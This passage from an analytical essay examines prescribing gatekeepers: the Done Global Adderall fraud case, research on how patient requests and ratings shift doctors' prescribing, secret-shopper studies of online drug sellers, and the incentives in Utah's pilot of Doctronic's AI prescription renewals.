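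This pay gave clinicians the same interest in approvals that the company had. Done also fired, or chose not to hire, clinicians who resisted.

Brody himself prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 patients without evaluating any of them or opening any of their records. That is about 60 pills each, a month's supply at two a day. If he signed once for each patient and took the 30 seconds he admitted to, signing took him about 55 hours in total. He told Ruthia He that his dream job would pay him "WITHOUT EVER HAVING TO SEE OR TALK TO THE PATIENT[s]".

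Clinical leaders repeatedly warned both executives that they would face "legal consequences". Ruthia He told staff who raised concerns that she would buy a luxury car for the "first person to get arrested". When one prescriber doubted that the prescribing was legal, Brody told her to prescribe "no matter what and not worry about going to jail".

Three mothers testified that Done ignored their attempts to stop it from prescribing to their children, some of whom had bipolar disorder or Adderall-induced psychosis. According to the charges, the executives carried on after learning that patients had overdosed and died, and that people were posting instructions online for getting Adderall through Done.

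These warnings are strong evidence against the explanation that earlier standards were too strict. That argument can justify a quicker diagnosis or a lower threshold for a first prescription, but not another month of stimulants for someone whose mother has just reported a psychotic episode. Acting on such a report would have cost Done little more than the subscription.

Besides revenue, Done had a target for customer approval. Internal documents described a "customer-first" philosophy, under which the company sought higher approval ratings than America's highest-rated retailers. People who want a stimulant are likely to give a better rating to a company that supplies one, so this target, like the subscription, gave Done a reason to prescribe stimulants, even though a company could set such a target without mentioning prescriptions.

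### What insurers, pharmacies, journalists and advertising platforms did

Insurers were among several outside parties that could have refused something Done needed. They could require prior authorization, in which the prescriber must justify a drug before the insurer will pay for it. Patients paid for Done's subscription themselves, but many would presumably have canceled if they had also had to pay full price for the pills. So Done falsely told insurers that it followed the DSM-5, that it used urine drug screens and that patients had already tried non-stimulants without success. Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers paid about $12.3 million based on these statements.

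Prior authorization failed because insurers relied on claims from a company that earned money when they approved its requests. They might have caught the claim about non-stimulants by checking their own records for earlier payments, at least for patients they had covered for some time. Asking for the drug screen results would have tested another claim.

In 2022, The Wall Street Journal described clinicians who felt pressured to prescribe stimulants, and others who wrote prescriptions much faster than a thorough evaluation would allow. The articles prompted a DEA investigation, which the Journal reported that September, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done convicted in Adderall fraud scheme*. Ruthia He and Brody responded to the coverage by lying about Done's policies.

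Pharmacists share legal responsibility for controlled substances and can decline a prescription they distrust. At about the same time, in 2022, CVS, Walmart and the online pharmacy Truepill refused to fill prescriptions from both Done and Cerebral, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Chutes & Ladders*. Done falsely told pharmacies that it had robust compliance measures. By 2023 some pharmacies were refusing prescriptions from any clinician at Done Health, the affiliated medical practice that Brody owned on paper. Internal documents showed that Ruthia He then created a second entity, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around these refusals.

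The pharmacies had identified the right company, and the subscription was of little use to patients if pharmacies wouldn't fill their prescriptions. But the pharmacies blocked prescriptions by the name of the practice, so Done could evade the blocks by using a new name. Blocks based on individual prescribers or unusual volumes of stimulants would have been harder to evade.

Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Done Global Federal probe expands to five more people* reported that Google and TikTok suspended Done from their advertising services in mid-2024, after the arrests. Done had recruited most of its patients by then. The platforms had a financial reason to delay, since Done was a paying customer.

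### The prosecution

Federal agents took longer to act than the pharmacies. In February 2023 they stopped Ruthia He on her way to a flight to Hong Kong, and she surrendered her passport. They arrested her and Brody on June 13, 2024. The Journal had reported the DEA's investigation 21 months earlier. The prosecution was the Justice Department's first criminal drug distribution case against executives of a telehealth company. Soon afterward the department also charged an operations executive and four prescribers connected with Done.

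After Done received a grand jury subpoena, Ruthia He told employees to discuss sensitive business on encrypted messaging apps. She also deleted documents and told others to do the same. One of the deleted documents encouraged clinicians to provide Adderall even to patients without ADHD. Her obstruction led to a separate conviction and gives reason to doubt that the surviving records are complete.

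On November 18, 2025, the jury convicted both defendants of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distributing them, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. Each faced up to 20 years in prison. At the sentencing on July 7, 2026, a woman told Judge Charles Breyer that her brother died after a Done clinician misdiagnosed him and he relapsed. Breyer fined each defendant $1 million in addition to the prison terms, and each will spend three years under supervision after release. Telehealth and Telecare Aware reported that month that Brody plans to appeal.

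Done itself remained in business. Prosecutors tried to settle with the company before and after the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Telehealth Firm Indicted on Alleged $100 Million Adderall Scheme* (2025). The talks failed, and a grand jury indicted Done Global and Mindful Mental Wellness in December 2025. The Justice Department usually settles with companies, as it did with Cerebral. The maximum fine on the drug charges is twice the gross profits or other proceeds, so it could approach $200 million if a court counted all of Done's revenue. As of July 2026, Telehealth and Telecare Aware had found no further news of the case.

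### The defense

Done mainly argued that it was a technology platform and that clinicians used their own judgment about what to prescribe. Ruthia He's lawyers made a related argument when they asked Breyer to dismiss the charges. She isn't a doctor, and they said the indictment didn't show that she intended to sell unauthorized drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Telehealth Founder Seeks Dismissal of Federal ADHD Drug Charges* (2024). Breyer refused in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Telehealth Founder Fails to Beat ADHD Drug Charges Ahead of Trial* (2025) reported that he found the indictment gave her adequate notice of the charges, but emphasized that his ruling had no bearing on what prosecutors would have to prove at trial.

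The platform argument is weaker because the clinicians were not free to refuse. Done decided how long they could spend with a patient, whether they were paid for a second visit and whether they could end treatment. Ruthia He, who had no medical training, had the final say over clinical practices, so she could influence prescriptions without signing them.

Brody couldn't rely on the same argument, because he was a doctor and had signed thousands of prescriptions. His lawyer said that Brody had worked to expand access to ADHD treatment, had not intended to break the law and had become a scapegoat, as Stempel reported for Reuters after the verdict. At sentencing Brody apologized and said he had "relied too heavily on my own judgment", although he had signed prescriptions without looking at the patients' records.

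The argument that Done improved access is stronger. Done said that tens of thousands of Americans relied on it for mental health care, and some of them certainly had ADHD. For those patients, the cost, waiting and paperwork of ordinary care amounted to wrongful refusals, and Done reduced those barriers. But it could have made first appointments easy to get and still paid clinicians for follow-up. The prohibition on discharges and the unread refill requests did not help new patients get a diagnosis.

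### Patients who depended on Done

On the day of the arrests, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned in the title of a national health alert that disrupted access to prescription stimulants "Could Increase Risk of Injury and Overdose". Officials were concerned partly that patients might turn to illegal sources for the drugs. When the Justice Department announced the company's indictment 18 months later, it pointed patients to the same alert, a directory of health centers and a crisis line.

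Done stayed open after the arrests. It promised to keep treating its patients and was still running a website at the time of the verdict. But patients who did lose access had few easy alternatives, because a new clinician might want a full evaluation before prescribing a stimulant, and a pharmacy might be wary of another online prescription. In *Telehealth stimulant conviction*, a commentary on the case, the psychiatrist Lesaca (2025) says pharmacies across the country began refusing prescriptions from digital-only companies, including some that benefited patients.

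Access was poor even before the arrests. Aremu (2026), in *Examining Regulatory Classifications and Social Determinants of Health*, analyzed a federal survey from October and November 2023 that included 141 adults who used telehealth for ADHD and took medication for it. Of those on controlled drugs, 75.8% had difficulty filling their prescriptions, compared with 45.7% of those on other drugs. A nationwide stimulant shortage probably explains much of the gap, and the survey can't show how much was due to pharmacies' distrust of telehealth. Thirteen of the participants had bought medication online without a prescription, and all thirteen also reported difficulty getting it through a pharmacy, which fits the pattern the CDC was worried about, though the group is small.

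Prosecutors argued that Done had made the shortage worse. If so, its wrongful approvals also harmed people who had never used the company, because some patients with valid prescriptions found their pharmacy had run out. It is unclear how much Done contributed to the shortage.

Abruptly closing a lax gatekeeper does more harm the more of its patients had a real need. Cerebral could give its existing patients months to move elsewhere, but an arrest has to come without notice, so public agencies have to find other care for the patients. Done's automatic refills made this harder, because a new clinician trying to tell which patients really needed the drug would have found some records with no examination for years.

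### Which parts were fraud

Some of what Done did would be illegal in any form. The company lied to insurers to get paid and to pharmacies so they would keep filling prescriptions, and Ruthia He destroyed evidence. These acts led to the convictions for health care fraud and obstruction.

The drug distribution convictions don't depend on lies of that kind. A prescription for a controlled substance is legal only if it has a legitimate medical purpose and the prescriber is acting in the usual course of professional practice. A prescription can fail that test because of how the prescriber reached the decision, even if the patient turns out to have ADHD. According to *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, an analysis by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, prosecutors used Done's subscription, automatic refills, limits on visits and method of paying clinicians as evidence of what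 its executives intended. The firm warns other telehealth companies that having a licensed clinician sign each prescription may not protect them.

Most of these features also exist in milder forms that a lawful company might adopt:

| Feature | A form that leaves room to refuse | Done's form |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refill request | The prescriber checks the record and contacts the patient if something has changed | The prescriber signs on the strength of the message |
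| Short first visit | The clinician can book a paid second visit | The company pays for no further visits |
| Pay by volume | The clinician earns the same for refusing as for approving | Only patients who get a prescription count toward pay |
| Second opinion | A second clinician also reviews a sample of approvals | Patients who complain about a refusal get one |

The milder forms would still raise approvals somewhat. A company that charges a subscription loses money when a refused patient leaves, however it pays its clinicians, and reminding patients to request refills will produce more requests. Each feature also has a legitimate purpose. Automatic requests keep patients with ADHD, who may be forgetful, from running out of medication, and short visits let a clinician see more people.

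Done's features did far more damage together than any one would have done alone. A hurried diagnosis matters less if the clinician sees the patient again a month later, and an automatic refill request is fairly safe if someone reads the record before signing. Done's clinicians had little time at the first visit, were not paid to correct mistakes afterward, and lost income if they tried.

How often a prescriber refuses refills is a better test of whether anyone is checking the requests than how quickly they are approved. Among thousands of patients on stimulants, some will develop psychosis or heart trouble each year, and a few will die. If the prescriber refuses almost none of the requests, probably no one is checking them. Speed alone is a poor test because software that renews prescriptions, as Doctronic's does in Utah, might read a patient's whole record in less than the 30 seconds Brody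 took to sign without reading anything.

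## What doctors and websites do when patients ask for a drug

Prosecutors pursued Cerebral and Done because the companies' conduct was extreme, so the two are a poor guide to how ordinary gatekeepers behave. Most doctors have no prescribing target and earn nothing extra for writing a prescription. A patient's request can still change their decisions, and researchers have measured how much.

### Actors who asked for an antidepressant

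For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues recruited 152 primary care doctors in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. Over a year, actors made 298 unannounced visits to these doctors. The actors were 18 middle-aged white women with health insurance, according to I.M. Matters (2010). In about half the visits, the actor described major depression. In the rest, she described adjustment disorder, a milder low mood that follows a stressful event and is harder to justify treating with an antidepressant.

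The researchers randomly assigned each actor to ask for a particular brand of antidepressant, to ask for medication in general terms, or to ask for nothing. Doctors suspected that they had seen an actor in only 13% of cases. They prescribed an antidepressant at these rates:

| The actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
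| A particular brand | 53% | 55% |

The symptoms within each column were the same, so a change in who was asking cannot explain the differences. Each figure is based on about 50 visits and could be off by about 14 points either way, but most of the effects of asking are larger than that.

Requests also reduced undertreatment. The researchers counted care as minimally acceptable if the doctor offered an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Among the actors who described major depression, 98% of those who asked for a drug in general terms got at least one of these, as did 90% of those who named a brand. Only 56% of those who asked for nothing did, so the doctors' usual threshold for offering care was too high.

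Whether requests do more good than harm depends on how they are made. Suppose a doctor sees depression and adjustment disorder equally often, and an antidepressant helps patients with depression but harms those with adjustment disorder. A general request adds 45 prescriptions per 100 patients with depression and 29 per 100 with adjustment disorder. It does more good than harm if the benefit of an appropriate prescription is more than about two-thirds of the harm of a wrongful one. A brand request adds 22 per 100 patients with depression and 45 per 100 with adjustment disorder, so the benefit would have to be more than about twice the harm.

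When the actor named a brand, doctors prescribed about as often for the milder condition as for the serious one. Leniency alone doesn't explain this, because a lenient doctor would still prescribe more often to the sicker patient. Perhaps a general question prompts a doctor to think about treatment, while a brand name makes the doctor focus on whether to refuse.

*Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression*, from the National Institute of Mental Health, reports that requests also raised the share of visits in which doctors considered and recorded a mental health diagnosis, from 65% to 88% for the depression role and from 18% to 50% for the adjustment disorder role. An auditor who read only the charts would therefore find a diagnosis to support many of the extra prescriptions. Kravitz and colleagues could judge the diagnoses without relying on the charts because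 they had written the symptoms themselves.

Nobody in the trial paid the doctors to say yes. They may have taken the request as evidence that the patient was suffering, or wanted to please her, which would be a human version of sycophancy. Doctors worry that refusing will lower patients' satisfaction, although according to I.M. Matters, studies conflict on whether it does.

Doctors may respond more to what they think a patient wants than to what the patient asks for. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of outpatients with acute coughs in several countries, found no significant link between asking for antibiotics and getting them. It also found that doctors who believed a patient wanted antibiotics had 12 times the odds of prescribing them. Some of that link may run the other way, since a doctor who has decided to prescribe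 may be more likely to believe that the patient wants the drug. The doctors' guesses about which patients were satisfied matched the patients' own answers hardly more often than chance would produce.

### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Online platforms show doctors how satisfied each patient was. In a 2018 study that Healthcare Dive summarized, Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic examined 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections, handled by 85 doctors. About 66% of the visits led to an antibiotic, which does nothing against the viruses that cause most such infections. Patients gave the top rating to 91% of visits that ended with an antibiotic, 86% of those that ended with some other drug and 72% of those that ended with no prescription. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a similar pattern in more than 12,000 children's visits,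 where doctors who prescribed an antibiotic were over three times as likely to get five stars.

These differences produce only a small gap in average ratings. If every visit without top marks got four stars, a doctor who gave antibiotics to everyone would average 4.91 stars, and one who never prescribed anything would average 4.72. But WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles* reports that patients on the platform often choose their own doctor and distinguish between 4.7 and 4.9 stars. Companies also tend to judge doctors by their percentile, according to Advisory Board (2018), so a tenth of a star can matter a good deal where most scores are high.

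If refusals bring worse ratings, approvals can rise without any manager setting a target. A doctor who notices the pattern has a reason to refuse less often. Even if no doctor changes, patients will move toward those who already prescribe freely. If one doctor prescribes to 80% of patients and another to 40%, and patients split evenly between them, the platform's approval rate is 60%. If the first doctor's better ratings attract 60% of patients, the rate rises to 64%. An operator that chooses between two versions of an AI agent by their user ratings would favor the more approving one in the same way, but much faster.

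But ratings don't account for all of the 66%. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic later compared 19,003 virtual visits with 69,189 in-person visits in the same health system. They found more antibiotic prescribing online and, as HealthLeaders reported, attributed it to the limits of the platform. A doctor who can't examine a patient is less able to judge whether the infection is bacterial, and may prescribe an antibiotic to be safe. Martinez also pointed out that prescribing an antibiotic is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one. That pressure would be weaker for an AI agent, because a longer explanation costs its operator almost nothing.

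Chen (2018), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, combined Yelp reviews with Medicare claims to test whether being rated changes what doctors do. He compared primary care doctors who got their first Yelp rating between 2009 and 2015 with those who got theirs in 2016 or 2017. He looked only at patients who were already seeing the doctor, to keep the mix of patients constant. After the first rating, spending on lab tests and imaging rose by about $2 a visit, or 1.1%, and opioid prescribing did not detectably change. Chen calls this evidence suggestive, since it relies on the assumption that the timing of a first rating is unrelated to how a doctor practices.

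The incentive Chen studied was weak, though. An extra star brought a doctor only 1.2% more patients and 1.9% more revenue, mostly because few elderly patients choose a doctor on Yelp. Chen roughly estimates that one star raises demand by 38% among new patients who do consult it. At that rate, going from 4.7 to 4.9 stars would bring about 8% more patients. On a telemedicine platform where patients browse doctors by rating, the pressure to prescribe could be considerably stronger than what Chen observed.

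A company can also push its clinicians to prescribe less. Included Health trains its clinicians in when to withhold antibiotics and uses role-play to teach them how to explain a refusal. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examines 47,695 of the company's rated visits for upper respiratory infections and bronchitis, which the paper describes as conditions that never call for an antibiotic. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 14.8% of these visits, almost 75% below published telehealth rates for upper respiratory infections and about 50% below those for bronchitis.

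Ratings stayed high, with patients giving five stars to 97.7% of visits with an antibiotic and 92.4% of visits with no prescription. That gap is about 5 points, compared with the 19 Martinez had found. Clinicians often prescribed something else, such as a cough medicine or a nasal spray. In the 2018 data, prescribing a different drug closed about three-quarters of the ratings gap between an antibiotic and no prescription.

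Patients who were prescribed nothing were still much more likely to give the worst rating. They gave one star to 2.4% of their visits, compared with 0.1% for patients who got an antibiotic. A manager who judged clinicians by their complaints would see a far stronger case for prescribing than one who looked at average ratings.

The study of Included Health had no comparison group, so the company's low prescribing may be partly due to its patients or the clinicians it hires. The study also left out diagnoses such as sinusitis, which sometimes justify an antibiotic. A clinician who wanted to prescribe one could have recorded sinusitis instead, and Kambam and colleagues note that researchers have seen such relabeling after other campaigns to reduce antibiotic prescribing.

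### Test patients at online sellers

Online sellers that specialize in a single type of drug already have a good idea what a visitor wants. In 2022 Justin Dubin, a doctor at Northwestern, approached seven companies that sell testosterone treatment across the United States, posing as a 34-year-old patient with low energy and a low sex drive who hoped to have children. The Hospitalist's *Getting testosterone online is easy. Solid advice, not so much* gives his testosterone level as 675 nanograms per deciliter, more than twice the cutoff of 300 that American urologists use for low testosterone. Testosterone treatment can also reduce fertility, so his hope of having children was another reason to refuse.

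Six of the seven companies offered him testosterone anyway. According to Endocrine News' *Direct-to-Consumer Online Platforms Expand Access, but Often Fail to Convey Risks*, six had no testosterone cutoff for treatment. The seventh treated only men below 450, and was presumably the one that turned him down. Even that limit is well within the normal range of 264 to 916. Only one company asked about recent heart problems or plans for children. Half quoted a treatment goal above 1,000, which is higher than normal.

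These were wrongful approvals, and companies that sell the treatment have an obvious reason to make them. But Dubin did not test ordinary clinics with the same story, and they also prescribe testosterone loosely. Endocrine News' *Testosterone Therapy in Men May Be Overprescribed, Inconsistent with Clinical Guidelines* reports that University of Michigan researchers reviewed the charts of 200 men diagnosed with low testosterone and found that only a small number of those given the hormone had received the recommended tests. It is therefore unclear how much of the six-out-of-seven figure comes from selling online and how much from habits common throughout medicine.

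In a larger study, the simulated patient met the criteria for treatment. Between August and December 2025, Ashwin Chetty and colleagues at Yale applied to 49 websites for GLP-1 drugs, a class of weight-loss medication that includes semaglutide and tirzepatide. According to AJMC (2026), 45 of the sites issued a prescription and 34 mailed the drug, with a median time to prescription of a day or less. HealthDay's *GLP-1 'Secret Shopper' Study Finds Gaps in Online Prescribing* (2026) reported that only 13 sites required a video visit and three a phone call. The rest relied on questionnaires, which a clinician sometimes reviewed in five minutes or less, according to epocrates' *GLP-1 telehealth sites prescribe fast, skip screening* (2026).

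The 45 approvals out of 49 mainly show that these sites rarely refuse eligible customers. They don't prove that the sites have a low threshold, because the patient qualified. Approval was the right answer, and a very careful seller would also have approved.

STOP Obesity Alliance's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* reports that only about half of the prescribing sites asked about eating disorders, and only a third requested measurements such as blood pressure. Sites that don't ask about eating disorders can't turn away patients because of them. *Starvation ketosis following self-administered tirzepatide obtained via online services* describes a young woman who got the drug online and was later diagnosed with anorexia. Her doctors wrote that checking her weight and asking about eating disorder symptoms might have prevented the harm.

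Of the four sites that didn't supply a prescription in the end, two wanted blood tests first and one objected that the patient already had a prescription. The fourth approved the request, then withdrew the prescription because the patient's photograph didn't match the weight on the form, which was invented. RACGP's *Alarm over quick prescriptions for GLP-1s online* reports that when sites asked for photographs, the researcher at first sent pictures of only the upper body.

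### Patients sent by drug makers

Some telehealth companies get their patients directly from a drug's manufacturer. Eli Lilly and Pfizer run websites that describe their drugs and link to telehealth companies whose clinicians can prescribe them. The offices of four US senators investigated these arrangements, and Durbin, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Big Pharma's New Sales Scheme*, published the approval rates. Most cover the second half of 2024:

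| Telehealth company | Patients who had a visit | Share given a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Form Health | 3,759 sent by Lilly | 72% |
| 9amHealth | 620 sent by Lilly | 83% |
| Cove | 15 sent by Lilly | 100% |
| UpScriptHealth | 325 sent by Pfizer | 85% |
| Populus | All who paid for a consultation | Over 95% |

The 100% figure for Cove comes from only 15 people. The figures for 9amHealth are more interesting because the company also reported that 61% of all its patients received no prescription. It therefore prescribed to 39% of patients overall, but to 83% of those Lilly sent.

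People who click through from a drug maker's website have often decided what they want, and many may qualify for it, so differences between the patients could explain the whole gap. But 9amHealth also assigns only four of its clinicians to patients from Lilly, and those four may prescribe more readily than their colleagues. In *Drugmaker telehealth deals risk unnecessary prescribing, Senate probe finds*, Ovalle quotes Chad Ellimoottil, a telehealth researcher at the University of Michigan, as saying it is hard to draw conclusions without the underlying data. 9amHealth said its clinicians decide independently and on medical grounds alone.

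The senators' staff found no payment per prescription. Lilly's contracts with its three partners totaled $942,500, and everyone involved said that the money did not depend on the volume of prescriptions. But Lilly does learn how many of the patients it sends to each partner get a prescription. Such contracts generally run for three years, and a partner that wants another contract has a reason to keep that number high even if nobody at Lilly mentions it.

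Cove and Populus also let patients name the drug they wanted before a clinician saw them. This resembles the antidepressant trial, where doctors no longer prescribed more for the serious condition than for the mild one when patients asked for a brand.

UpScriptHealth told job applicants that its clinicians could complete six to ten visits an hour, and the senators' staff took this as a sign of cursory care. That pace allows six to ten minutes a visit, which is not unusual. The average visit at Included Health took 9.2 minutes, and its clinicians refused most patients an antibiotic. UpScriptHealth's advertisement counted a denial as a completed visit, so if the company pays clinicians by the visit, they earn no more for approving a request than for denying it.

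### Websites that refund refused customers

Someone can now open a telehealth site without a medical license or a drug maker's backing. *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026), a TIME investigation, describes hundreds or perhaps thousands of small sites, many lightly regulated. An entrepreneur picks a condition and buys advertising, and other companies supply the doctors and the pharmacy. Customers typically fill out a form that a clinician reviews within hours, and the prescription often renews automatically.

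One such entrepreneur, Elliot Tabibian, started his first site at 18 after hearing that a friend had paid $200 for a medical marijuana card and a 30-second phone appointment. At 22, he runs a site that helps drivers get a medical exemption from limits on tinted car windows, and it promises a full refund to anyone who isn't approved. Since refused customers pay nothing, the operator's gain from an approval, R in the earlier formula, is the entire price.

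The harm from a wrongful approval often falls on someone other than the operator. Chad Wittekind, who treats elderly patients in Ohio, told Semuels about a man whose blood pressure kept dropping for no apparent reason. After many questions and appointments, Wittekind learned that the man was taking an erectile dysfunction drug from a website and had been too embarrassed to mention it. Another of his patients got a weight-loss drug despite having a body mass index of 18.7, which is close to underweight. One clinician's anecdotes can't establish how often such sites approve people they shouldn't, but they suggest that the operator's share of the harm (the s in the formula) can be close to zero, because the site may never find out that anything went wrong.

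### Measuring a threshold with matched cases

Dubin could count only wrongful approvals and Chetty only wrongful refusals, but measuring a gatekeeper's threshold requires both. Researchers can write pairs of cases that differ only in the facts that settle the decision, such as two men with the same symptoms but testosterone levels of 200 and 675. Independent experts should first agree on the right answer to each case, because disputed cases would make the error rates less reliable.

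Suppose that two online clinics each receive 400 requests a month and approve 256 of them, or 64%. Researchers send both clinics the same matched cases. The strict clinic approves 90% of the cases that warrant the drug and 10% of those that don't, while the lenient clinic approves 98% and 30%. The two can have the same approval rate only if their real patients differ:

| | Strict clinic | Lenient clinic |
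|---|---|---|
| Appropriate requests | 270 | 200 |
| of which approved | 243 | 196 |
| Inappropriate requests | 130 | 200 |
| of which approved | 13 | 60 |
| Total approved | 256 | 256 |
| Wrongful refusals | 27 | 4 |
| Wrongful approvals | 13 | 60 |

With the earlier figures of $1,000 for the benefit and $9,000 for the harm, the strict clinic's approvals produce a net gain of $126,000 a month for its patients, while the lenient clinic's produce a net loss of $344,000.

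The two error rates also help distinguish leniency from poor judgment. A clinic that only lowers its threshold for approval makes more wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals, while one that judges cases badly makes more of both. The two clinics in the example are about equally good at judging cases, so they differ almost entirely in their thresholds.

With one more assumption, researchers can estimate the thresholds themselves. Suppose that a clinic's impressions of appropriate and inappropriate requests follow two bell curves of equal width. For a request that the clinic only just approves,

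odds of being appropriate = (appropriate requests ÷ inappropriate requests) × L,

where L is how much more often such a borderline impression comes from an appropriate request than from an inappropriate one. The strict clinic's two error rates are equal, which makes L equal to 1. The odds are then 270 to 130, for a threshold of about 0.68. For the lenient clinic L is about 0.14 and the two kinds of request are equally common, so its threshold is about 0.12. Both are below the 0.9 that would serve their patients. The same calculation for a real clinic would need an estimate of its patient mix, which test patients can't supply.

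Researchers would also need to send about 60 inappropriate requests to each clinic to reliably distinguish one that approves 10% of them from one that approves 30%. Dubin and Chetty sent one patient to each seller, which is enough to describe a market but not any particular company. Kravitz and colleagues needed a year for their 298 visits.

AI agents are much cheaper to test, and researchers have already tested AI models with simulated patients who press for a drug. An agent can handle thousands of cases in a day, including borderline ones that show more precisely where it starts approving requests. An outside tester may still need the operator's permission, or a way to keep the operator from recognizing the test accounts and treating them more strictly.

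Matched cases could also show whether money affects how readily clinicians approve a drug. At 9amHealth, researchers could send half the cases through Lilly's website and the other half directly. If the clinicians approved both halves at the same rates, the gap between 83% and 39% would come from differences between the patients. If they approved more of the unwarranted cases that arrived through Lilly, the partnership would be making them less strict.

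## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah lets AI agents decide on prescriptions through a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends some rules for a company for a limited time and monitors the results. Doctronic, whose agent renews existing prescriptions, signed its agreement with the state in October 2025 and launched the service around the turn of the year. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the system needed no doctor, but it still needed one at that point.

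Nobody has shown that Doctronic's agent overprescribes, and early results suggest that it is more cautious than the doctors who check it. But the state plans to phase out most of those checks, so it matters what the company will then gain from an approval and how much the early results can show.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Doctronic described the process in a proposal that became part of its agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Both sides signed the agreement, although its title includes the word "draft". A patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service. The identity check is meant to stop people from using several accounts to collect extra drugs, as some of Cerebral's patients did. The patient then photographs the pill bottle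 or an old label. The software checks that the name matches the patient's, reads the drug and dose, and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the agent passes the request to a doctor.

The agent then interviews the patient, asking what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any lab tests the patient should have had. The software checks a commercial database for dangerous drug interactions, and the whole process takes a few minutes, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

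The agent then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the request. It escalates when a case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and a pharmacist with doubts can send a renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine lab monitoring. Most of the drugs treat common conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol and depression, though the list also includes sildenafil for erectile dysfunction. The patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, whereas Done's automatic refills had no such limit.

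These restrictions prevent much of what went wrong at Cerebral and Done. A human clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug, and few people have a reason to lie to get blood-pressure tablets. The remaining danger is that the drug is no longer right for the patient. The state office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts is a poor guide to this, because it shows what the patient picked up but not their kidney function, blood pressure or a doctor's note to stop the drug. The agent depends mostly on the patient for those facts, and the patient may not know them.

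### What Doctronic earns from an approval

Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to the technology site Techdatorom. In the earlier worked example, where the operator expects to pay $450 of the harm from each wrongful approval, a single $4 fee would put the operator's threshold at about 0.99, which is stricter than the 0.9 that suits users.

Doctronic earns more from patients who return. Matt Pavelle, its co-CEO, says repeat use is "off the charts" and that many patients go straight on to renew a second or third drug, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Someone who renews three drugs every 30 days would pay $144 a year. If a refusal cost Doctronic all of that, its threshold in the example would fall to 0.68. With 90-day renewals, the patient would pay $48 a year and the threshold would be about 0.89. A flat fee per renewal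 therefore gives the company a small reason to prefer shorter renewals.

The cost of doctors probably matters more than the fee. A doctor who costs $120 an hour uses up the $4 fee in two minutes, so the company could lose money on almost any request that a doctor reviews properly.

But Doctronic also sells video visits with doctors for $39, and the agreement doesn't state who pays after a request is escalated. If the patient had to buy a visit, Doctronic would take in almost ten times as much from escalating the request as from approving it. If Doctronic covers the cost of the doctor's time itself, it has a financial incentive to approve.

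Doctronic employs the doctors who check its agent. The agreement calls them "in-house" physicians and doesn't specify how the company pays them. If they receive a salary or a flat fee per review, they have no personal stake in the answer, unlike the clinicians at Done. But Doctronic benefits if its doctors usually agree with the agent, because that helps the company move to a phase with less review.

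The state also weakened one reason a doctor might object. Its licensing division agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient, though patients can still sue. This agreement is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched".

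### What the company has to report

Every month Doctronic must tell the state how many requests its agent accepted and denied, how many of each its doctors reviewed, and how often the doctors agreed with the agent. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. This is much more informative than Cerebral's first-visit metric, because the agreement rates for acceptances and denials give some idea of how often the agent wrongly approves or refuses a request.

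The agreement also lists benchmarks for each phase of the pilot, without setting a target for any of them:

| Phase | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One | Share of eligible requests approved, agreement with doctors, successful delivery to the pharmacy |
| Two | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time from request to pharmacy |

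The satisfaction measure is the Net Promoter Score, which is based on how likely customers are to recommend a service. In the telemedicine studies, patients gave lower ratings when they didn't get the drug. Escalating a request also takes longer than approving it instantly. Both benchmarks introduced in phase three will therefore tend to improve if the agent approves more requests, and doctors stop reviewing most of its decisions in the same phase.

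The pilot is supposed to make renewals quicker and easier, so the state has to measure speed and satisfaction to tell whether it has succeeded. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the pilot also tracks safety and whether patients keep taking their medication. The risk is that the company will focus on the numbers that are easiest to improve, since delays are visible the same day but a bad renewal may take months to do harm.

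Utah's FAQ says the state writes its agreements "so that a company gains nothing by escalating less". Doctronic's agreement has no term that would achieve this. For example, it doesn't require the company to pay for a fixed number of doctor reviews whether or not the agent asks for them.

### Three phases of review

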